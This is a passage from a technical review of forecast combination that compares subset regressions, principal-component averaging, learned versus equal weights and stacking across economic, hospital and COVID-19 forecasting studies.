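where the z's are k of the deviations, or k random sums of them. With k = 0, this is a regression on an intercept and the simple average. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 makes the simple average itself the starting point, and the regression then explains the average's error, y − f̄, using the deviations.

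Let cᵢ be the coefficient on deviation i after averaging over all the regressions, counting zero where it was left out, and let c̄ be the mean of the N values. With a = 0 and b = 1, the combined forecast is f̄ + c₁d₁ + … + c_N d_N, so the weight on forecast i is

wᵢ = 1/N + cᵢ − c̄

These weights always add up to one. The deviations add up to zero, so one of them is redundant and k can't usefully exceed N − 1. Increasing k now moves the combination from the simple average to the estimated optimal (Bates-Granger) weights, which it reaches at k = N − 1.

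#### A case with three forecasts

The three forecasts in the earlier search for non-negative weights had error variances of 1, 1.2 and 2, with covariances of 0.6, 1.1 and 0.9. Their simple average has an MSFE of 1.044. The first forecast's deviation from that average has a variance of 0.244 and a covariance of 0.144 with the average's error, so its coefficient is 0.59. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the second forecast and −0.76 for the third.

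Suppose the forecasts are 2.0, 1.4 and 3.2. Their average is 2.2, and the deviations are −0.2, −0.8 and 1.0. With k = 1, the three regressions change the average by −0.12, −0.26 and −0.76. The mean change is −0.38, which gives a combined forecast of 1.82.

The table compares this method with plain subset averaging, using the true variances and covariances. The plain version also needs the target's variance, which is 3.5 here, including 0.5 that nobody could forecast.

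| k | Plain weights | MSFE | Weights with the simple average kept | MSFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3.500 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.044 |
| 1 | 0.29, 0.27, 0.22 | 0.953 | 0.51, 0.42, 0.06 | 0.866 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.34, 0.02 | 0.818 | 0.79, 0.45, −0.24 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 0.72, 0.41, −0.22 | 0.771 | – | – |

The plain version has the lowest MSFE because the full regression can also rescale noisy forecasts. Estimating a and b would let the other version reach 0.771 too, but would add two coefficients.

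The two methods differ most when the forecasters agree. If all three forecasters predict −3% and the historical mean is 2%, plain averaging with k = 1 gives −1.9%. The version with a = 0 and b = 1 gives −3% for every k, because all the deviations are zero.

#### How much this can gain

If the deviations have equal variances and equal correlations with one another, averaging over subsets keeps k/(N − 1) of the learned differences in weights. This is the same as moving the least-squares weights a fixed share of the way towards equality. The earlier formula for the best k then becomes

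k = (N − 1)LT / (N − 1 + LT)

where L is the proportion by which the simple average's MSFE exceeds the optimal one. With 20 forecasts, 80 quarters and L = 5%, the best k is about 3. The expected MSFE is then 4.1% above the optimum, compared with 5% for the simple average and 24% for fully learned weights. Subset averaging avoids nearly all the damage from learning, but its gain over the simple average is less than 1%. With L = 20%, the best k is about 9, and the MSFE falls from 20% above the optimum to 11%.

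If some forecasts are wildly wrong, they distort f̄ and therefore every deviation, so the median or a trimmed mean is a better centre. Random projections also need standardised deviations, just as they need standardised predictors.

The regressions can also include other variables, and Liu and Vasnev's results suggest adding the previous error of the simple average. In Bates and Granger's forecasts of airline traffic, adding half of last month's combined error to the next combined forecast lowers the MSFE from 150 to 103. In the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, Liu and Vasnev find that a coefficient of about 0.5 is a good starting point, although most of the benefit disappears for forecasts four quarters ahead.

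### A test with principal components

No published study appears to have tested this remedy with random subsets or random projections. The support for it comes from the algebra and from a related method for electricity prices, which *PCA Forecast Averaging* introduced in 2020. That method subtracts the average of the forecasts from each forecast and from the price, then divides both results by the spread of the forecasts. It regresses the transformed price on a few principal components of the transformed forecasts and then reverses the transformation.

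Uniejewski and Maciejowska (2022), in *LASSO Principal Component Averaging*, used principal components to combine 673 forecasts of each hour's price, all from one model fitted to windows of 56 to 728 days. The test covered 916 days in four markets. In the German market, the mean absolute error was 5.275 for the simple average, 5.030 with one component, 5.007 with five and 5.080 with 20. As with k, a moderate number of components worked best.

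Centring on the average can therefore improve on it by about 5%, but this case is favourable for two reasons. First, the regressions used 182 days of hourly prices, or 4,368 rows, about as many as a thousand years of quarterly data would provide. Second, the long windows produced hundreds of nearly identical forecasts, which the simple average counts separately. An equal average of three short and three long windows had an error of 5.059, achieving about 80% of the improvement from five components.

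### Kozyrev's test on US GDP growth

Kozyrev started with 117 monthly indicators from FRED-MD and used each to forecast current-quarter GDP with a simple neural network. The network averages past values, giving more weight to periods that resemble the present. It forecasts the ratio of the indicator to GDP, and dividing the indicator's known value by this ratio gives the GDP forecast. The evaluation covers 138 quarters, from the end of 1988 to the start of 2023.

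Some of the forecasts are absurd. For the first quarter of 2023, most lie roughly between −2% and 2%, but the extremes reach several hundred per cent in both directions. Such outliers make the plain mean useless, so Kozyrev compares the random subset combination with the median and with an autoregression on the previous quarter's growth.

Each small regression has an intercept, k randomly chosen forecasts and no restrictions on the weights, as in the plain version of the method. In some versions, Kozyrev first screens the forecasts every quarter, keeping a forecast only if it is significant at the 1% level in a regression of past growth on that forecast alone.

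The table gives errors relative to the autoregression's, for one of the two ways in which the neural network handles trends.

| Combination | Forecasts used | k | Absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | all | – | 0.696 | 0.428 |
| Median | screened | – | 0.700 | 0.455 |
| Random subsets | screened | 5 | 0.570 | 0.334 |
| Random subsets | screened | 10 | 0.556 | 0.299 |
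| Random subsets | all | 10 | 0.561 | 0.321 |
| Random subsets | screened | 20 | 0.581 | 0.332 |

The best version's absolute error is about 20% below the median's, and its MSFE is less than half as large. For the first quarter of 2023, the small regressions' forecasts all lie roughly between −0.5% and 2%, so averaging them makes sense even though averaging the original forecasts didn't.

The regressions reduce the effect of outliers because a forecast that varies wildly gets a small slope. Suppose growth has a variance of 4 and a forecast equals growth plus independent noise with a variance of 10,000. Its slope is about 0.0004, so a forecast 600 points below its average lowers that regression's forecast by only 0.24 points. In a simple average of 117 forecasts, it would lower the result by about five points. In Kozyrev's regressions, the coefficients on the forecast based on bank reserves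 are all between about −0.002 and 0.001, while most of those on the payroll employment forecast are between zero and one.

#### Why the best k was small

Kozyrev's best k was 10, whereas Boot and Nibbering recommended fairly large subspaces. One reason Kozyrev gives for the difference is that the record of forecasts is too short to estimate large regressions well. This agrees with the formula for the best k, which falls as the record gets shorter. Kozyrev's other reason is that finished forecasts are already close to the outcome, so fewer are needed to track it. That reason is weaker for this set of forecasts because it contains extreme outliers.

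The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds. Boot and Nibbering got similar average results for any k from 10 to 30, and Kozyrev's error rises only from 0.556 to 0.581 when k goes from 10 to 20.

#### What the comparison leaves open

Kozyrev reports running 50 versions, although the listed options give only 40 combinations, and the published table includes only the nine best. Choosing the best k after seeing the results makes the method look more accurate than it is. But all nine have absolute errors between 0.556 and 0.584, so this choice can't explain most of the gap between the method and the median.

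The choice of benchmarks is a bigger limitation. The autoregression uses only the previous quarter's growth, while the other forecasts use indicators for all three months of the current quarter, which Kozyrev assumes are already available. The median is a fairer comparison, but it isn't corrected for bias or scale. A regression of growth on an intercept and the median would show how much of the gain comes from that correction alone. The study also omits a trimmed mean, ridge or lasso regression on the same forecasts, and significance tests.

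The gain would probably be smaller for a survey of professional forecasters. Such panels rarely contain forecasts wrong by hundreds of points, so the simple average already works well and the regressions have fewer mistakes to correct.

### Attributing the forecast with Shapley values

A policymaker may want to know which forecasts pulled the combination down in a given quarter. Kozyrev works this out with *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. A player's share is the amount the player adds to a group, averaged over all the groups they could join. Here the players are the individual forecasts, and the winnings are the gap between the combined forecast and the historical average.

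The number of possible groups doubles with every added forecast, so the general calculation is impossible with 117. In a linear regression, a forecast's share is simply its coefficient times its distance from its own past average. For random subsets, Kozyrev averages the coefficient over the regressions that include the forecast, then multiplies by the proportion of regressions that include it:

contribution = (proportion of regressions) × (average coefficient) × (forecast − its past average)

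If a forecast is in a tenth of the regressions, has an average coefficient of 0.5 and is now 4 points below its past average, it contributes 0.1 × 0.5 × (−4) = −0.2 points. Without the factor of 0.1, the contributions wouldn't add up to the gap.

In the first quarter of 2009, forecasts based on industrial production made the largest negative contributions. In the second quarter of 2020, the largest came from these and several employment forecasts, and the payroll employment forecast alone contributed −1.97 points. The forecast based on the average length of unemployment never contributed much, and the screening left it out until 2009.

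These contributions accurately show how the combined forecast was calculated, but they are a poor guide to which indicators carry unique information. The shortcut treats each forecast as if it could move while the others stayed still, but forecasts based on different measures of industrial production move together. Small subsets also divide the contribution among similar forecasts. Screening can also make the contributions misleading. The forecast based on the federal funds rate passed the screen in only seven of the 138 quarters, yet contributed −0.58 points in one of them, at the end of 2010. Kozyrev links this to the run-up to the 2011 US debt-ceiling crisis, but a forecast that enters so rarely and has such a large effect may have passed by chance.

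### Random projections of forecasts

No published study appears to have tested random projections on a pool of finished forecasts. Kozyrev mentions randomly weighted sums as an alternative to subsets but tests only subsets. Newer work on subspace methods, such as *Regularized Random Subspace Regressions*, still uses economic predictors as inputs.

*High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand*, a study of hospital admissions in Singapore, comes closest to using subsets and projections on the forecasts themselves. It combines 16 forecasts in several ways and compares the results with those of complete subset regressions and random projections. But it applies these two methods to the underlying weather, pollution and admissions data instead of the 16 forecasts. Both are generally about as accurate as the mean and the median of the forecasts.

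Projections are always slightly more accurate than subsets in that study, but their regressions are also much smaller. At the lowest setting, a subset contains one environmental variable and one other type of illness, each with eight weekly values, so it adds 16 predictors, while the projection adds only two. The result is therefore weak evidence about which method would combine finished forecasts better.

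*Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (Yang, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2024) improves forecasts of several series at once, whereas the methods above combine several forecasts of one series. It forms extra series as weighted sums of the original ones, forecasts those too, and then adjusts all the forecasts so that they are consistent. With two series, for example, one can forecast half their sum and half their difference. Adding these two forecasts gives a second, indirect forecast of the first series, which the adjustment combines with the direct one. If the covariances of the forecast errors are known, adding more sums never increases any series' error variance. But the covariances have to be estimated, and for 122 US economic series the errors began to rise again once there were more sums than series. The weights in the sums can be random, but principal components worked better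 on both of the real datasets tested.

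## How learned combinations compare in independent trials

The inventors of a method usually choose the data, competing methods and settings for its first test. Comparisons of several methods on the same data are a useful check on those first results, especially when the people running the comparison did not invent most of the methods. Two such comparisons include complete subset regressions (CSR), and one of them also includes random projections, but both apply these methods to raw predictors. The rest mainly test learned weights on finished forecasts.

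### Monthly US economic series

Leroux and colleagues compared 19 forecasts of seven US series: industrial production, employment, two measures of inflation, share prices and two exchange rates. The models range from simple autoregressions to factor models of 134 monthly indicators. Three of the 19 are CSR forecasts, with k set to 1, 10 and 20. They estimated every model on the latest ten years of data and tested the forecasts over 540 months.

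The study combines the 19 forecasts in five ways. The simple average, median and trimmed mean ignore past errors. The other two methods weight each forecast by the inverse of its past MSFE. One counts all past errors equally, and the other reduces an error's influence by 5% a month, so an error from two years ago counts 29% as much as a new one. Neither uses the covariances between the forecasts' errors, and the study includes no weights estimated by regression. The table gives the MSFE relative to that of an autoregression.

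| Target and horizon | Simple average | Median | Inverse-error weights | Inverse-error weights, recent errors count more | CSR, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, 1 month | 0.834 | 0.841 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.848 |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.613 | 0.623 | 0.636 |
| Employment, 1 month | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.860 |
| Employment, 12 months | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.720 | 0.727 | 0.735 |
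| Change in inflation, 1 month | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.979 |
| Change in inflation, 12 months | 1.064 | 0.931 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 1.355 |
| S&P 500 returns, 1 month | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.972 | 1.039 |
| S&P 500 returns, 12 months | 0.976 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.054 |

Inverse-error weights make almost no difference for employment or share returns, and they reduce the MSFE for industrial production by at most 3.5%. But for inflation 12 months ahead they reduce it by 19% or 22%, probably because a few of the models are very poor. The worst has an MSFE almost 16 times the autoregression's, so inverse-error weights give it about a sixteenth of the autoregression's weight, while the simple average weights the two equally. The median does not use past errors and still achieves more than half of either reduction, so most of the benefit seems to come from ignoring bad forecasts.

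CSR with k = 20 gave the best forecasts of employment at every horizon from two to eight months, and of industrial production at some of them. In these cases its MSFE was about 2% to 5% below the simple average's. But its inflation forecasts were worse than the simple average's at every horizon. For share returns eight months ahead, its MSFE was 45% above the autoregression's, while k = 1 gave a small improvement. A k that works well for a predictable series can make forecasts much less accurate for one that is hard to predict.

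Combinations were also less dominant in recessions. During these periods, an individual factor model beat every combination for industrial production at each horizon, but the winning model varied by horizon, so a forecaster would have struggled to pick it in advance.

All the Diebold-Mariano tests compare a method with the autoregression, so they don't show whether any method reliably beats the simple average. A larger gain over the autoregression can also be less certain. For share returns from one to four months ahead, the simple average had the lowest MSFE, about 3% to 4% below the autoregression's, but none of these gains was significant. At one month, CSR with k = 1 reduced the MSFE by only 1.5%, but this gain was significant at the 1% level. Its forecasts probably stayed close to the autoregression's, so the difference between their errors varied less.

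In the published version of this work, Kotchoni and colleagues report that their combination of regularisation and model averaging can predict share returns at short horizons, where the simple average had done best. The combination also gave the best inflation forecasts at longer horizons, while a simple model based only on past inflation did best at short horizons. The working paper's data end in 2014, before the pandemic.

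### Emergency admissions in Singapore

*High-dimensional point forecast combinations for emergency department demand* covers weekly admissions for 16 causes from 2009 to 2018, forecast one to 12 weeks ahead. The mean, the median, inverse-error weights, linear regressions, an adaptive elastic net and a random forest combine the same 16 finished forecasts, while complete subset regressions and random projections use the raw predictors.

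The regressions, elastic net and random forest had little data to learn from. The researchers kept the last 30% of the ten years for forecasting, fitted the second stage to the first 70% of those forecasts (roughly 110 weeks) and tested it on the rest (roughly 47 weeks). With 16 weights and an intercept, estimation error should add about 16% to the MSFE of an unpenalised regression.

As such a short record would suggest, the learned combinations were about as accurate as the mean and the median for most causes, but they were clearly more accurate for infectious diseases and respiratory infections. The adaptive elastic net beat the unpenalised regressions for almost all causes and horizons, and the random forest beat the linear methods for most causes. Making the weights add up to one slightly increased the error. A regression without an intercept did so badly that the researchers left it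 out of their chart.

The scheme with the best results weights each forecast by the inverse of its latest squared error, but its advantage probably isn't real. As the formula is written, the latest error is the one for the week being forecast, which nobody could know in advance. If two models forecast 100 and 110 admissions and the outcome is 109, their squared errors are 81 and 1, so the second forecast gets 99% of the weight and the combination is 109.9. Inverse-error weights based on the whole record were only slightly better than the mean and median.

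The same suspect scheme affects the significance tests, since a quarter of the comparisons involve it. For each cause and horizon, the researchers compared four simple combinations with 16 single models, and between 53% and 86% of these 64 comparisons significantly favoured the combination. The tests don't compare learned weights with equal ones.

### Learning from thousands of series

A forecaster with many similar series can learn weights from all of them at once, as the runner-up in the 2018 M4 competition did. The third-placed team also used unequal weights, based on the recent accuracy of its statistical models. Early rounds of the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, had strengthened the case for simple averaging. According to *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), forecasters typically use the same weights for every series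 in a dataset, and either keep them equal or base them on accuracy in a validation period.

Bosch and colleagues tested learned combinations on 50 datasets from many fields, with about 90,000 series in total. Their 11 base models include statistical models, neural networks, boosted trees and one pretrained model. They compared 31 ways of combining the forecasts, 18 of them linear models that differ mainly in whether the weights vary by series, horizon or quantile. They built the forecast record by training each base model five times, each time holding out a later stretch of data.

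Multi-layer stacking combines the forecasts of the combination methods themselves. It fits 14 of these methods to the first four held-out stretches and uses them to forecast the fifth. A *greedy ensemble* then combines the 14 forecasts. It starts empty and repeatedly adds the forecast that most reduces the error. It can add the same forecast more than once, so a forecast chosen in three of ten rounds gets a weight of 0.3. Finally, multi-layer stacking refits the 14 methods to all five stretches.

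The table gives average errors relative to the median of the 11 forecasts. The quantile loss scores forecasts of nine points in the distribution, and the absolute error scores a single forecast.

| Combination | Quantile loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best single model in validation | 1.001 | 1.026 |
| Weights based on accuracy | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| Greedy ensemble | 0.952 | 0.975 |
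| Linear model | 0.947 | 0.975 |
| Nonlinear model | 1.011 | 1.033 |
| Best stacker in validation | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 0.954 |

The linear model's error is 5.3% below the median's on one measure and 2.5% below on the other. Weighting each model only by its accuracy achieves a large part of this reduction. The nonlinear model is worse than the median, though it improved most when Bosch and colleagues gave it more validation data.

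The linear result looks slightly better than it should, because each row shows the method of its kind with the best average rank on the test data, and there were 18 linear models to choose from. The median was chosen over only one alternative, the mean. Multi-layer stacking did not benefit from this selection, since Bosch and colleagues tested only one version of it.

These averages come without a significance test, but the results include Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. The linear model leads the median by 220 points, which corresponds to winning about 78% of the time, or on 39 of 50 datasets. If the two were equally good, a lead that large would rarely arise by chance. The extra layer leads the linear model by 86 points, or about 31 wins in 50, which is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

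The extra layer in multi-layer stacking reduced quantile loss by only 0.2% and absolute error by only 2.2%, while the typical extra training time rose from seconds to several minutes. The layer helped more with weaker base models. After Bosch and colleagues removed the five best base models, multi-layer stacking had a quantile loss 3.2% below the linear model's. Multi-layer stacking tended to do badly on the 11 datasets where the combination methods differed most in accuracy, perhaps because the final layer learns from only one held-out stretch of data.

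### Intensive-care patients and pretrained models

In *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) forecast 94 measurements for intensive-care patients over the next 24 hours, using five hospital databases. Their 14 models include two pretrained ones, Moirai and TiRex-2, which were not trained further on the hospital data. Each measurement has its own weights, which are the same for all patients and all hours ahead.

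The weights are non-negative and add up to one, and those for rarely recorded measurements also shrink towards a fixed pattern. In this pattern, the five models with the best past accuracy on that measurement get weights in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. With n past observations of a measurement, the learned weights contribute n/(n + 500) of the final weights, which is half with 500 observations and 90% with 4,500.

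The combination's mean squared error was 6.1% to 11.0% lower than the best single model's, and the gain was significant on all five databases in randomisation tests. The next table shows where the average gain comes from.

| Combination | Reduction in error against the best single model |
|---|---|
| Same five models for every measurement, equal weights | 4.9% |
| Best five models for each measurement, equal weights | 7.0% |
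| Best five models for each measurement, weights by rank | 7.2% |
| Learned weights with shrinkage | 8.7% |

Learned weights have an error about 4% below that of an equal average of the five models that are best overall. More than half of this gain comes from choosing which models to average for each measurement. Diebold and Shin's rule of discarding most forecasts and averaging the rest also works well here, although the discarded forecasts differ from one measurement to the next.

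Fracarolli and Riezler found that learned weights beat simple averaging only when the weights were constrained. Some measurements have fewer observations than there are models, so unconstrained weights can be extreme. Their score counts every measurement equally, so a few sets of extreme weights can cancel small gains on other measurements.

The pretrained models were not especially accurate, but they received some weight because their errors were less like those of the other trained models. Their pretraining data may have included the four public databases, but that can't explain the overall result, because the gain was largest on the fifth, which is private.

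When the pool also included boosted trees and two standard statistical models, the trees were the best single model on all five databases. Learned weights still reduced the error by 2.9% to 5.9%, and the reduction was significant on four of the five, but equal weights no longer beat the best single model.

### COVID-19 forecasts

Patients in the fitting and test data came from the same hospitals and, broadly, the same years, so the models' relative accuracy had little reason to change. Epidemic forecasters had no such stability. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, report on the ensembles behind the official US forecasts. Every week, research teams sent in forecasts for each state, one to four weeks ahead. The learned version used the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks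 and gave each a weight proportional to

exp(−θ × relative score)

where a lower score is better. Only θ has to be estimated. At θ = 0 all ten teams get the same weight, and at θ = 5 a team with a score of 0.7 gets 2.7 times as much as one with 0.9.

Ray and colleagues found that learned weights beat equal weights for both cases and deaths during the development period, up to April 2021. They then fixed their methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Learned weights again did better for deaths but worse than the equally weighted median for cases.

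The difference arose because the best teams changed less for deaths than for cases. Reported cases give early warning of deaths, and a few teams used them well throughout, so their past scores were a good guide. Cases have no comparable early indicator. In July 2021, only one team predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it quickly earned a large weight. It then predicted further growth as the wave receded, and within weeks it had the worst score of all. Much the same happened with another team in the Omicron wave.

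Limiting each team's weight reduced the damage. In a weighted median, a team with more than half the weight practically decides the forecast. Ray and colleagues tried limits from 0.1 to 0.5 on past data, and limits of 0.2 to 0.3 greatly improved case forecasts. The official ensemble adopted 0.3 in January 2022. They chose this limit after seeing the failures, so they probably overestimated the improvement.

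In Europe, learned weights did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. Because about half of the teams covered only a few countries, choosing the ten best teams overall left some countries with very few forecasts, which may explain part of the result.

The equally weighted median also generally beat the equally weighted mean, often by a wide margin. Software errors or faulty data occasionally led some teams to submit absurd forecasts, which could badly distort the mean.

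### Economic forecasts through the pandemic

Two studies of economic data include the 2020 shock. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) combines three inflation forecasts, one from microdata (individual records instead of totals), one from macroeconomic data and one from past inflation. The forecast from past inflation beat the one from microdata at every horizon before 2020, but did worse than it at nearly every horizon afterwards.

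The study uses *Fixed Share*, an algorithm designed for such reversals, to learn the weights. After each outcome, the algorithm raises the weights of the forecasts that did well, then redistributes a small part of the total weight among all of them so that no weight gets too close to zero. Suppose a forecast starts to do so well that its weight relative to the others doubles every month. From a weight of one in a million, it would need 20 months to reach half of the total. If the algorithm redistributes 3% each month among three forecasts, no weight falls below 1%, and the same forecast would need only six months.

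Before 2020, the combination performed about as well as the forecast from past inflation. Afterwards it performed better at every horizon, as it put more weight on the microdata forecast. The study's four main results don't include a comparison with an equal average of the three forecasts.

Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, combines estimates of Singapore's current GDP growth from 2017 to mid-2023 using a simple average, a weighted average and an exponentially weighted average. Combining the strongest individual models reduced the errors further. But the test covers only 26 quarters, so a few pandemic quarters could determine which average looks best. The significance tests compare the combinations with standard benchmarks such as a random walk, not with each other.

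### Record length, number of forecasts and stability

The next table sets out the main comparisons of learned weights with an equally weighted mean or median.

| Data | Forecasts | Record for learning the weights | Ranking of forecasts | Learned against equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 19 | Up to 45 years, monthly | Changes over time | 0–3.5% lower MSFE |
| Singapore admissions | 16 | About 110 weeks | No major break | Similar for most causes |
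| 50 mixed datasets | 11 | Five stretches of many series | Varies by dataset | 2.5–5.3% lower error |
| Intensive care | 14 | Thousands of patients | Stable | About 4% lower error |
| US COVID-19 deaths | 10 | 12 weeks, all states | Fairly stable | Better |
| US COVID-19 cases | 10 | 12 weeks, all states | Unstable | Worse |

The first four rows of the table broadly fit the break-even calculation, in which learning N weights from T rows of data raises error by a fraction of about (N − 1)/T. In Singapore, this increase is about 14%, and the learned weights mostly failed to beat the mean. The 50 mixed datasets have 1,800 series each on average. Five forecasts per series give 9,000 rows of data, so learning shared weights on 11 forecasts would raise error by about 0.1%. Even if similarities between series made those rows a tenth as informative, the increase would be about 1%, less than the observed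 gains. The intensive-care data also fit, because learned weights did well overall but needed constraints for the measurements with few observations.

The calculation is less useful for US industrial production. Inverse-error weights ignore the covariances, so estimating them adds less error than estimating optimal weights, but they can also improve accuracy less.

The COVID-19 case forecasts don't fit this pattern. Twelve weeks, 50 states and four horizons give up to 2,400 scores for estimating a single number, which would make estimation error negligible if relationships were stable and each score added new information. But the Delta wave reached many states within weeks of each other, so the scores covered little more than one phase of one wave. They showed which team had predicted the rise, but contained almost no evidence about which would predict the peak.

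For teams with a record covering several waves, Ray and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on whether cases are rising or falling. The amount of useful data is then closer to the number of waves than the number of weeks. Economic forecasters have the same difficulty, since 80 quarters of data may contain only two or three recessions.
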